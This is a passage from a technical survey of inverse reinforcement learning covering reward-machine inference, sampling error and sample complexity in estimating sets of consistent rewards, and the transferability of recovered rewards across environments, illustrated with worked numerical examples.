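Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on two grid tasks and two block-stacking tasks, using exact action probabilities, a discount factor of 0.99 and a temperature of 1. In the first grid task, an agent patrols four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid in a fixed order and sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The second grid task adds a hallway between the rooms. In the stacking tasks, a robot moves three coloured blocks among three piles and has to produce certain arrangements in order.

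| Task | States | Nodes in the true machine | Depth used | Sufficient depth | Negative examples | Machine found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 6 | 256 | 7,264 | the true one |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 4 | 9 | 144 | 241,435 | the true one |
| Stack in order | 60 | 3 | 9 | 540 | 31,656 | the true one |
| Stack in order, avoiding one arrangement | 60 | 4 | 8 | 960 | 24,763 | a smaller one, with 3 nodes |

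For the patrol task, the solver returned six machines that were identical except for the numbering of their nodes. The hallway version has fewer states but needed longer histories, because the agent passes through the hallway between rooms. The shortest label history that reaches the last node is A, hallway, B, hallway, C in the hallway version, compared with A, B, C in the original.

These figures assume that the machine is non-stuttering, meaning that if a label takes the machine into a node, reading the same label again keeps it there. The observer can then treat histories as identical if they differ only in how often a label repeats. In the patrol task, this cut the negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 seconds to 0.8. The algorithm found the true machine with or without the assumption. In the two-room example, the assumption would have ruled out the wrong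 machine at depth 3.

The assumption suits tasks where it doesn't matter how long the agent spends on each stage. It rules out the machine that switches between two nodes at every step, even if that is the agent's true machine.

### Two endings that look the same

In the last stacking task, the robot must produce one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has separate nodes for these two outcomes, but the smallest machine that fits has only one.

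After either ending, nothing the robot does affects its reward, so it moves blocks at random and its behaviour can't show which ending it has reached. Its earlier choices do show that it prefers success, and the three-node machine can reproduce them by giving a different reward for entering the shared node after success than after failure. At a discount factor of 0.99, a single reward of 100 on success is worth as much as 1 per step forever, so the behaviour doesn't show whether the robot gets its reward all at once or over time. This makes no difference for predicting the robot's moves, but someone who used the machine's current node to check whether the job was done would count failures as successes.

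When Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit. They conclude that singling out a machine of the true size requires longer histories. Longer histories can't do this for this task, because the robot acts at random after both success and failure, so no history can distinguish the two endings. The fourth node can duplicate another in many ways. Letting the robot end the episode would help, because it would then do so less often after success than after failure.

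Xu and colleagues, who study the easier problem in which the learner observes the rewards, justify choosing the smallest machine by Occam's razor. They also explain why the search uses a SAT solver. Even with observed rewards, deciding whether some machine with at most k nodes fits the data is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. When the rewards are hidden, the smallest machine keeps only the distinctions that affect the agent's actions in one environment. It is a sensible summary of the behaviour but weak evidence about how many stages the agent's task has.

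*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents an earlier method that also infers reward machines from behaviour alone. The method searches for the most probable machine under a different simplicity preference, a prior that favours zero rewards and transitions from a node back to itself. In one test, the demonstrator earned a reward of 2 for delivering strong coffee to an office and 1 for weak coffee. An agent trained on the inferred machine averaged 2.0 per episode, while the demonstrator, who made occasional errors, averaged 1.37. The method needs to know the exact number of nodes and the list of possible rewards, and it is not guaranteed to find a policy-equivalent machine.

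### When no rewards fit the smallest machine

The proof about depth concerns the machine's nodes and transitions. It doesn't show that suitable rewards exist for them if each reward may depend only on the node and the label, and sometimes no such rewards exist.

Suppose an agent starts in one of two halls, each next to a red room and a blue room. It chooses a room and then walks to an exit, where it gets a reward of 1 if it came through a red room. The exit is one step from the first hall's rooms and two steps from the second hall's. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the agent chooses red 62 per cent of the time in the first hall but only 56 per cent in the second, because the reward there is further away.

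No state shows different behaviour after different histories, so the solver returns a machine with one node. That machine has one reward for red rooms and one for blue rooms, and the agent's later rewards are the same whichever colour it chose. Under this machine, the agent would choose red equally often in both halls, which it doesn't. A machine with a second node that records the visit to the red room fits the observed behaviour exactly.

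The observer can guard against this by adding a node whenever the last step finds no rewards that fit. Shehab and colleagues also describe another option, letting the rewards depend on the state and action as well. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues then guarantees a fit, but this brings back the much larger ambiguity that the restriction was meant to remove.

### Estimated probabilities and real mice

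All these results assume exact action probabilities. When the probabilities are estimated from a finite record, almost any two histories appear to produce different behaviour, and a single incorrect negative example can prevent the solver from finding any machine. Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a pair of histories as a negative example only if the difference in behaviour is too large to be plausibly due to chance. They also use a solver that satisfies as many negative examples as possible instead of requiring all of them.

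For the simpler stacking task, 1,000 demonstrations of 20 steps each left 24 possible machines, 5,000 left four, and a million left two, which are the true machine with its states numbered differently. In the task with the forbidden arrangement, even a million demonstrations did not rule out a machine in which passing through that arrangement has no lasting effect. To rule it out, the observer has to see the robot return to the first arrangement after the forbidden one, which rarely happens when the robot moves blocks at random.

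They also ran tests on a simulated robot arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in order. They divided its positions and speeds into 17.4 million states and collected a million trajectories. Between 1.4 and 1.9 per cent of the negative examples were false, and no machine satisfied all the negative examples. The more tolerant solver found two different machines. It found the same two when they used the true machine to remove the false examples, so the remaining ambiguity came from which histories the data covered.

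Their only test on real animals used recordings of thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 positions, one of which had water. From 200 trajectories of 22 steps, the algorithm recovered a two-node machine in which a mouse first heads for the water and then explores or goes home, which agrees with what other researchers have seen the mice do. But the rewards fit poorly. The policy they produce was at a distance of 2.66 from the observed one, compared with 2.97 for a random policy. A three-node machine did slightly worse than the two-node one, at 2.71. About 92 per cent of the action probabilities in the observed policy were zero, and the researchers had to raise these to 0.05 before they could take logs.

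The non-stuttering assumption may be part of the problem. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) models mice from the same experiment, which could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. Every position except home and the water has the same label, so a non-stuttering machine can't register how long a mouse has been wandering between the two. Sheng and colleagues instead use a small recurrent neural network to infer which of several rewards the mouse is pursuing at each step. With three rewards, they found one mode for seeking water, one for going home and one for exploring. Their model predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier method that kept a fixed window of history, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. They set the number of rewards themselves, partly to match earlier work, so their result supports the switch between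 water and other aims more than any particular number of stages.

### Learning the labels as well

Someone has to choose a label for each state, and a poor choice can hide the event the agent is tracking. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) removes this requirement by learning the labels and the machine together. The observer compares histories of states instead of histories of labels, and the solver gets extra true-or-false variables for each state's label. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two state histories, the labels and transitions must send those histories to different nodes. The same depth, |S| × u_max², is enough, by the same argument about cutting out repeated triples.

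There are far more histories of states than of labels. In the patrol task without labels, depth 9 was enough to recover both the machine and the four rooms, up to renaming, but it produced about 414 million negative examples, which take up almost 25 gigabytes. The paper therefore proposes an active method that chooses which histories to examine:

1. Solve the problem at a small depth and take a sample of the machines that fit.
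2. Generate pairs of longer histories that end in the same state.
3. Prefer pairs for which about half the sampled machines predict the same node and half predict different nodes.
4. Find out the agent's action probabilities after the best pairs, add any new negative examples, solve again, and repeat with longer histories.

Suppose half the sampled machines place two histories at the same node and the other half place them at different nodes. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, the machines that place them at the same node are ruled out. If it acts the same way after both, no machines are ruled out, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

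In the patrol task, the active method started at depth 6 with 1,152 candidates and could examine 250 pairs for each further step of depth. With a sample of 200 machines, only the true machine and its renamings remained by depth 13 in 29 of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average. The active method stored 0.15 gigabytes of negative examples and took about an hour, half as long as the exhaustive search.

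In the second task, a warehouse robot repeatedly visits a pickup point and then a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. More than 150,000 candidates fit at the starting depth of 3. With a sample of 100 machines, all 15 trials reached the true machine by depth 12, whereas random pairs had produced no useful constraint even at depth 20.

These savings depend on querying the agent's exact action probabilities after any chosen history. This is easy with a simulated agent, but with a person or an animal, the observer would have to recreate the same history many times and count the choices. The paper presents its method as a foundation that still needs to be adapted to finite data. Murjani and Patel (2026) prove in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that choosing the histories can still be essential in environments whose transitions depend on history. Some pairs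 of candidate automata remain equally likely however much data a fixed policy produces, and a search of their product finds the action that would distinguish them.

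## Estimating the set of consistent rewards from limited demonstrations

An observer with a finite record of the agent's behaviour faces two kinds of uncertainty. One is the ambiguity among rewards that fit the exact policy, which more of the same data cannot remove. The other is sampling error. For example, an agent that stays in A 20 per cent of the time may do so on 24 of its first 100 visits, or on 16. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) first define the set of equally plausible rewards as if the observer knew every policy and transition probability, then examine what changes when the observer has to estimate them.

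### Sampling error in the two rooms

Take the softmax agent with a temperature of 1 that chooses B 80 per cent of the time, and suppose the observer correctly believes that its reward depends only on the room. R(B) − R(A) is then the log odds of moving from A divided by the discount factor of 0.5, so any error in the log odds doubles. After n visits to A, the estimated log odds have a standard error of roughly

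1/√(np(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the rarer action. For 100 visits and p = 0.2 this is 1/√16, or 0.25, so the estimate of R(B) − R(A) has a standard error of 0.5 on a true value of 2.77. An observer who saw the agent stay 24 times would estimate 2.31, and one who saw it stay 16 times would estimate 3.32. (A long record with 100 visits to A would also contain about 400 visits to B, and pooling the choices from both rooms cuts the standard error to 0.22.)

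With a million visits to A, the standard error from that room alone is 0.005. The standard error covers only sampling error, so it would be just as small for the agent that only likes certain buttons, even though 2.77 is the wrong answer for that agent.

A stronger preference for B makes the agent stay in A less often, which leaves the observer with fewer examples of the rarer action. For 100 visits to A, the effect is as follows:

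| Probability of staying in A | True R(B) − R(A) | Standard error | Relative error | Chance that the agent never stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.00 | 0.41 | 41% | almost 0 |
| 20% | 2.77 | 0.50 | 18% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 5.89 | 0.92 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 9.19 | 2.01 | 22% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 13.81 | 6.33 | 46% | 90% |

The relative error is smallest when the agent stays about 8 per cent of the time, and below that it rises without limit. The last two rows understate the error, because the formula assumes that the record contains several examples of the rarer action. If it contains none, the estimated log odds are infinite. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests setting a floor on the estimated probabilities. This keeps the estimate finite, but the floor then determines its value. If the agent never stays, a floor of 1 per cent gives a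 difference of 9.19 and a floor of 0.1 per cent gives 13.81.

If an agent is exactly optimal and never randomises, a single visit to a state is enough to reveal its choice there, but the record may still miss some states. Lazzati and Metelli show that once the record covers every state such an agent visits, the observer can compute their reward centroid exactly. A state that appears in only 1 per cent of trajectories will be missing from a sample of 300 about 5 per cent of the time.

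### The distance between two sets

A procedure that returns a single reward converges, at best, to the reward its selection rule picks. The consistent set depends only on the policy, the environment and the behavioural model. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, give this as a reason for estimating the whole set. The selection rule can then be chosen later, so the number of samples needed reflects the difficulty of the inverse problem and not the rule.

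The estimated set contains the rewards that fit the estimated policy and transitions. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares it with the true set using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and time step.

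For the softmax agent with a state-only reward, the true set is the line R(B) − R(A) = 2.77. An observer who estimates this difference as 3.27 gets a parallel line. With rewards written as (R(A), R(B)), the nearest point on that line to (0, 2.77) is (−0.25, 3.02), so the two sets are 0.25 apart.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likens the two directions to recall and precision. Suppose the agent is exactly optimal, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the true set contains every reward with R(B) ≥ R(A). An estimator that returns every possible reward has perfect recall, but it includes (1, −1), which is at a distance of 1 from the nearest consistent reward, (0, 0). An estimator that returns only constant rewards has perfect precision, but it misses (−1, 1), which is at a distance of 1 from the nearest reward it returns. For imperfect demonstrators, Kim and colleagues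 prove a result that covers only precision. As their conditions tighten, every remaining reward gets close to one that makes the optimal policy optimal, but some such rewards may be missing.

This measure works only because the rewards are limited. Without limits, the set of rewards consistent with an exactly optimal agent's behavior is a cone, and any two different cones are infinitely far apart.

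When the limits are in place and rewards may depend on the action and the time step, small errors in the transitions produce small errors in the set. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the distance between the sets is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). To find ρ, one takes the total error in the next-state probabilities for each action, adds 1 if the observer is wrong about whether the agent ever takes that action, and multiplies the sum by the number of steps left; ρ is the largest result. For example, if the observer has the right actions and a total error of 0.01 with ten steps left, ρ is 0.1 and the sets are at most about 0.18 apart.

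This protection does not hold for rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose an optimal agent in a hall can press one of two buttons, and the episode ends after it collects the reward of the room it reaches. The first button leads to A or B with equal probability. The agent presses the second, which leads to B with probability 0.505 and otherwise to A, so R(B) ≥ R(A). An observer who estimates that probability as 0.495 will conclude that R(A) ≥ R(B). If the true reward is −1 in A and 1 in B, the nearest reward in the estimated set is 0 in both, at a distance of 1. The distance is the same however small the error is, as long as the estimate falls below 0.5. If rewards may also depend on the action, adding a bonus of 0.01 for pressing the second button is enough to make the true reward consistent with the wrong estimate.

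The same paper finds similar jumps when the reward must stay the same over time and when it must have a minimum margin. With the margin requirement, the estimated set can even be empty. So a restriction that removes ambiguity can make the estimate more sensitive to sampling error.

### How many samples the set requires

The results for exactly optimal agents guarantee an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the table, S is the number of states, k the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and d the number of features. "On request" means the observer can ask for samples of the next state and the agent's action in any state. The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

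| Work | Access to the environment | What the guarantee covers | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) | On request | Q-values for one reference reward from each set | γ²Sk/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | On request | The whole set, in Hausdorff distance | H³Sk(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Episodes from a fixed start | Policies planned with rewards from the sets | H⁵Sk/ε² |
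| Lazzati and colleagues, linear features and known policy | Episodes | The whole set, averaged over visited states | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes |
| Lazzati and colleagues, without features | Episodes | A score for each candidate reward | H³Sk(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes |

In every row, halving the error takes four times as much data, as in the two rooms. The rest of each formula is hard to compare across rows because the guarantees cover different things.

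*Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues with the first such analysis. Their criterion checks one reference reward from each set, so the observer has to predict the average next value for only one value function. The Hausdorff distance covers every reward in the set, and therefore every value function, so the observer needs the entire next-state distribution for each action. This requirement accounts for the extra S. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that no method can do better in the worst case, and that sampling every state, action and step equally often matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. If the transitions don't change over time, H³ becomes H².

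The constants still leave a wide gap between the lower bound and the guarantee for uniform sampling. For a grid of 256 cells with five actions, 15 steps, an error of 0.1 and a 3 per cent chance of failure, the lower bound is about 3 million samples, while the guarantee requires about 600 billion. The formulas help show what makes a problem harder, but they aren't useful for planning an experiment.

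Sampling on request is rarely possible outside a simulator. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer starts every episode in the same place and must travel to the states it needs to sample. The simple version of the algorithm explores where the reward is most uncertain. The full version chooses the exploration policy that should leave the least uncertainty, and it ignores policies that already look clearly suboptimal. Both versions have the same worst-case rate as uniform sampling on request under the same criterion, and the full version improves on that rate when the best action is far better than the second best.

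A test of this used an environment with four paths, one of which led to a reward. It measured how many samples each method needed to find a policy that fell short of the best by no more than 40 per cent of the gap between the best and worst policies. With 50 episodes between updates, the full version took 10,780 samples, random exploration 17,840 and the simple version 24,180. Uniform sampling on request took 1,900, a large practical difference despite the equal worst-case rates.

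### Fixed recordings and large state spaces

Many observers can't explore and have only a fixed set of recordings. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that the consistent set may then be impossible to learn, even from infinitely many recordings. Suppose the agent starts in B and always stays there. The observer could learn where "move" leads from B by trying it once, but can't learn this from any number of recordings.

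They therefore aim for two other sets: the largest learnable set inside the true one, and the smallest learnable set that contains it. In the example, with state-only rewards, the inner set contains the rewards with R(B) ≥ R(A), because these make staying optimal wherever "move" leads. The outer set contains every reward, since "move" might lead back to B and make no difference. One of their algorithms, PIRLO, shrinks its inner estimate and enlarges its outer estimate so that, with high probability, the inner one lies within the true set and the outer one contains it. A user can then accept a candidate reward in the inner estimate, reject one outside the outer estimate, and leave the rest undecided. Because of this caution, PIRLO needs more samples than their other algorithm, IRLO, which doesn't offer the same guarantee.

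A large state space makes estimation hard even when the observer can explore. In their work on scaling, Lazzati and colleagues study environments where rewards and transitions are linear combinations of d known features. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this structure can make the number of samples needed depend on d instead of S. But to estimate the consistent set, the number of observed choices must still grow at least in proportion to S. The features link the rewards of different states, but the observer can't use them to infer what the agent does in a state where it hasn't been observed. If the observer already knows the policy, the number of samples needed no longer depends on S, as in the fourth row of the table.

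The CATY-IRL algorithm scores each candidate reward by how much value the agent would lose under it by behaving as it did, so consistent rewards score zero. For an agent that starts in B and stays there, a reward of 0.1 in A and 0 in B scores 0.1, while a reward of 100 in A and 0 in B scores 100. A test for exact consistency would reject both without distinguishing between them. CATY-IRL estimates the scores and accepts candidates below a threshold. With linear features, the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. The estimated scores converge to the true ones, but the algorithm doesn't produce the set of consistent rewards.

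### Estimators for softmax agents

Recent work gives faster convergence rates for softmax agents. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes a known time horizon and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It studies a method that looks for weights whose softmax policy has the same expected total of each feature as the average in the recorded trajectories. With n trajectories, the squared error in the weights and the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence both fall in proportion to 1/n. The excess divergence measures how much worse the recovered policy reproduces the agent's trajectories than the best policy in the model does. Earlier error bounds fell only in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing them tenfold took 100 times as many trajectories rather than 10 times as many.

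As the number of demonstrations grows, the estimated policy converges to the agent's if some choice of weights fits it, and otherwise to the best available fit. The estimated weights converge to the true ones only if the model is right and every change to the weights changes behaviour. In the two-room example, a single feature for B meets this second condition, but separate features for A and B don't, because adding the same constant to both weights leaves behaviour unchanged.

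The paper's guarantee also allows large errors in some weights, because it multiplies the squared error by the curvature of the fitting criterion, which is small in directions that hardly affect behaviour. If the unknown weight is the log odds of a single choice in A, made with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p) and the squared standard error after n visits is 1/(np(1 − p)). Their product is 1/n whatever p is. The guarantee therefore looks equally good for p = 0.2 and p = 0.001, although after 100 visits the standard errors are 0.25 and 3.16.

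The rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. Random transitions add noise to the feature totals because chance affects which states the agent reaches. Maximum likelihood might avoid the resulting loss of accuracy, but it requires solving a non-convex problem, and it is not known whether any practical method achieves the best rate.

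Belomestny and colleagues need only one long record, provided the starting state soon stops affecting the agent's behaviour. They estimate the policy by maximum likelihood and compute their least-squares reward from it. If the policy has a fixed number of parameters and the model can represent it, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/N for N recorded choices. For continuous states, the rate depends on the number of dimensions. If the Q-function has bounded second derivatives, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data in four dimensions and 64 times as much in 20. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on N, so no method can achieve a faster rate in general.

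Both the policy and the least-squares reward converge as the record gets longer. For the agent that likes B, the estimated reward for staying there approaches 0.33, although the true reward is 2.77.

The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also converges to a normalised reward, the one with the weighted averages the observer chose. The bound on its error has one term for the classifier that estimates the policy and one for the regressions that estimate the Q-function. The classification term grows with 1/√p, where p is now a lower limit on all the true and estimated action probabilities, so lowering p from 20 to 1 per cent makes this term about 4.5 times as large.

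The bound also depends on the normalisation. If the observer fixes the reward of an action that the agent takes 1 per cent of the time, the bound is at least 10 times as large as it would be with the agent's own policy as the weights. This is a good statistical reason to fix the reward of a common action instead, but it doesn't make the assumed reward any more likely to be right.

In a simulation with 20 actions, the researchers combined 2,500 trajectories of behaviour with 5,000 separate trajectories of outcomes, which supplied the average reward in each state. The mean squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when the same method instead assumed that one action had zero reward, and 2.25 for an earlier method that made the same assumption. The assumption was correct in this simulation, so all three methods were estimating the true reward.

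Some estimators are designed for a specific use of the recovered reward. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error of a policy planned with the recovered reward in a second environment. The error grows when the demonstrations only weakly identify some of the hidden directions in its model, and when the new policy often visits states where the reward estimate is poor. The bound counts errors only in states the new policy visits. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) estimates a single number, such as the value of a new softmax policy under the recovered reward. It corrects a plug-in estimate based on how far the recorded steps depart from the Bellman equation. It fits the reward and value functions on separate data to avoid using the same noise twice.

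## Deciding whether the recovered reward is good enough for its use

With enough data, the least-squares estimate of the reward for staying in B converges to 0.33, even if the agent's true reward is 2.77. That error would invalidate a study of what the agent values, but it doesn't matter if the goal is only to find the best policy for the same building, because both rewards lead to the same policy.

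### A test for harmless ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a precise test. Let f be the function that turns a reward into the data the observer sees, and g the function that turns a reward into the result the observer wants. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The observer then doesn't need to know which consistent reward is the true one, since all of them give the same result.

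Suppose the data are a softmax policy and the observer wants an optimal policy for the same environment. Rewards with the same softmax policy differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and neither changes which policies are optimal, so the test is passed. An exactly optimal agent also passes if it takes every optimal action with positive probability, because its policy then shows directly which actions are optimal. (An agent that leaves out some of its equally good actions fails, since a constant reward might explain its behaviour.)

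Other uses demand more. The table assumes that the reward can depend on the action and that the observer knows the softmax agent's temperature.

| What the observer wants | From a softmax policy | From an exactly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy in the same environment | passes | passes |
| The ranking of all policies there | passes | fails |
| The agent's policy there at another temperature | passes | fails |
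| Whether the agent gets more reward in B than in A | fails | fails |
| An optimal policy after the transitions change | fails | fails |

The ranking matters because reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. For example, with the earlier fine for leaving B, an algorithm that found only two policies, staying in A forever and going back and forth, would pick the worse one.

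When transitions are random, even error-free comparisons of trajectories may not be enough for the easiest use in the table, because they don't always show how much the outcomes differ in reward.

### Swapping the buttons in room B

If the two actions in room B are swapped, "stay" takes the agent to A and "move" leaves it in B. Room A works as before. Every reward below exactly fits the softmax agent with a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 that chose B 80 per cent of the time in the original building. The last column gives the probability that an agent in B remains there after the swap.

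| Reward | "Stay" in A | "Move" in A | "Stay" in B | "Move" in B | Remains in B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button reward (log of the policy) | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 20% |
| Mixed reward | −1.61 | −1.22 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 63% |
| Room reward | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 80% |
| "Stay" anchored at 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | 2% |
| "Move" anchored at 0 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 37% |

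The button and mixed rewards are the two candidates from the earlier discussion of softmax policies. With the button reward, both rooms have a value of zero however the buttons work, so the agent still presses "stay" in B 80 per cent of the time, even though that button now takes it to A.

For the mixed reward we have to solve the smooth Bellman equation again, which gives values of −0.13 for A and 1.71 for B. In B, the Q-value of "stay" is 0.78 − 0.07 = 0.71, and that of "move" is 0.39 + 0.85 = 1.24. With this gap of 0.53, the agent presses "move", and so remains in B, 63 per cent of the time.

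Besides these five rewards, we can construct a consistent reward that predicts any percentage strictly between 0 and 100 by changing v(B) − v(A) in Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues. The original behaviour alone therefore gives no information about how often the agent will remain in B after the swap.

A planner can lose a lot this way. Suppose the room reward is the true one and someone computes an exactly optimal policy for the new building from the button reward. The policy goes back and forth between the rooms, which is worth 3.70 from B, while staying in B is worth 5.55.

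### Rewards that look at the next state

The ambiguity is worse if the reward can also depend on the next state. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues considers a reward R₁ learnt under transitions τ₁ but intended for use under transitions τ₂. For any table of numbers L(s, a), there is a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under τ₁, yet whose average under τ₂ is exactly L(s, a) for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

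For each such state and action, R₂ has to satisfy two linear equations, one for its average under the old probabilities and one for its average under the new ones. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

For example, suppose "move" in A works half the time and the average reward for pressing it is 1. In a new building it works 90 per cent of the time. A reward of −12.75 for arriving in B and 14.75 for failing still averages 1 in the old building, but −10 in the new one. This change in reward doesn't affect the agent's Q-values in the old building, or anything computed from them, including its optimal and softmax policies.

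The theorem allows rewards of any size, so it makes small changes look more dangerous than they often are. If "move" worked 51 per cent of the time in the new building, the rewards would have to be −549 and 551 to average −10. An observer who could rule out such extreme rewards would have some protection against small changes, though not against large ones.

The theorem also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute, and for a softmax agent shaping is the only ambiguity left. But this restriction assumes something substantive about the agent. In the swapped building, it means that pressing "move" in B brings the same immediate reward whether the agent ends up in A or stays in B. That is plausible if the reward reflects the effort of pressing a button, but not if the agent enjoys arriving somewhere.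 Without the restriction, the original behaviour does not constrain the rewards for the new steps, since the agent never took them.

### When the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter

For rewards that depend on the state and action, Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for using a reward in a new environment without fully identifying it. The observer has seen softmax agents with the same reward in two environments. These observations generalise to a third environment if every reward that fits both agents gives the same optimal softmax policy there as the true reward.

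Their Theorem 11 checks this by adding the new environment to the matrix from their identifiability test. The two environments generalise to the new one if and only if this raises the rank by exactly n, the number of states. This condition means that watching an agent in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward.

This can hold even when the reward is far from identifiable. For example, the bonus for sunny days does not affect the best policy in a building with a different climate, but it would in a building where the agent could walk to a sunnier room.

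In Rolland and colleagues' investment model, the two training environments, with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, weren't enough to identify the reward. Yet the condition held for a third environment with a much higher volatility of 0.6, and the recovered reward predicted the firm's behaviour there.

Rolland and colleagues also ask when two agents with different discount factors are enough to predict the behaviour of an agent with any third discount factor in the same environment. A sufficient condition is that one action commutes with all the others, meaning that the order in which the agent takes the two actions doesn't affect the probabilities of where it ends up. "Stay" commutes with the other actions in the original two rooms. The condition isn't necessary, since the prediction also worked in a grid where moves don't quite commute at the edges. Without it, though, the prediction can fail,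 as it does in a counterexample they found with two actions.

### How errors grow in a new environment

A rank condition assumes exact policies, and a reward that fits the data almost perfectly can still be the opposite of the true one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a true reward of 1 in the second state. The agent's actions have no effect on where it goes in one training environment, and a single action has a tiny effect in the other. The two environments pass the rank test, yet both agents are nearly optimal for a reward of −1 in the second state. When the agent can choose whether to leave the second state, it leaves 34 per cent of the time with the true reward and 64 per cent with the recovered one.

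The paper therefore replaces the rank test with bounds that use principal angles, which measure how differently two environments hide changes to the reward. Theorem 3.10 covers two agents in different environments. If each agent's policy falls short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the recovered reward, then a policy planned with that reward in any environment falls short under the true reward by at most

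ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

Here θ₂ is the second principal angle between the two training environments. The constants η and σ describe how strongly policies respond to changes in the reward and depend on the temperature, the discount factor and the range of possible rewards.

Theorem 3.11 covers a single agent and a particular new environment. The loss is at most

2 max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max)) / η,

where θ_max is the largest angle between the old environment and the new one, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible.

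With only two rooms, the second angle is also the largest, and it has opposite effects in the two bounds:

| Compared with the original building | Angle | 1/sin²(θ/2), for learning from both | sin²(θ), for moving from one to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons swapped in B | 37° | 10 | 0.36 |
| "Move" fails once in a hundred attempts | 0.11° | 1,000,000 | 0.000004 |

The swapped building is a bad place to use a reward learnt only in the original, but a good place to collect more data. That reward is well suited to the building with the slightly unreliable button, though collecting more data there would be of little use.

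The bounds are too loose for an observer to use in deciding how much data to collect. For two entropy-regularised agents, the constant in the bound includes a factor of exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward and τ is the temperature. In the two rooms, where R = 2.77, this factor alone is about 65,000. It grows as the temperature falls, because a nearly deterministic agent rarely shows how it would trade off its options.

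Experiments support the role of the angle. Researchers recovered a reward from two simulated agents crossing a grid, with wind blowing north for one and east for the other. They then tested this reward in a grid with a south wind, and in a windless grid where each action had the effect of another. Stronger wind in training increased the angle between the two grids, and the reward worked better in both tests.

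Theorem 3.7 of *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the loss when the training environments don't cover everything the new environment requires. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from changes to the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but not in any training environment, and more data from the same training environments doesn't reduce it.

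The researchers tested this in random environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training environments, then recorded its largest loss across 1,000 unseen environments. In one kind of training set, all ten environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some pairs were much more alike than others.

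| Method | Loss × 100, evenly different | Loss × 100, unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With a single training environment, copying the old policy worked better than inferring a reward and planning with it. The usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore depends on observing the agent in enough different environments.

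Some of the most informative environments were ones where the agent couldn't succeed. From a set of 100 mazes, the method often chose those whose goals were walled off. If the agent wandered at random there, the observer learnt that the agent had no preference among the ordinary squares.

### Using data from the new environment

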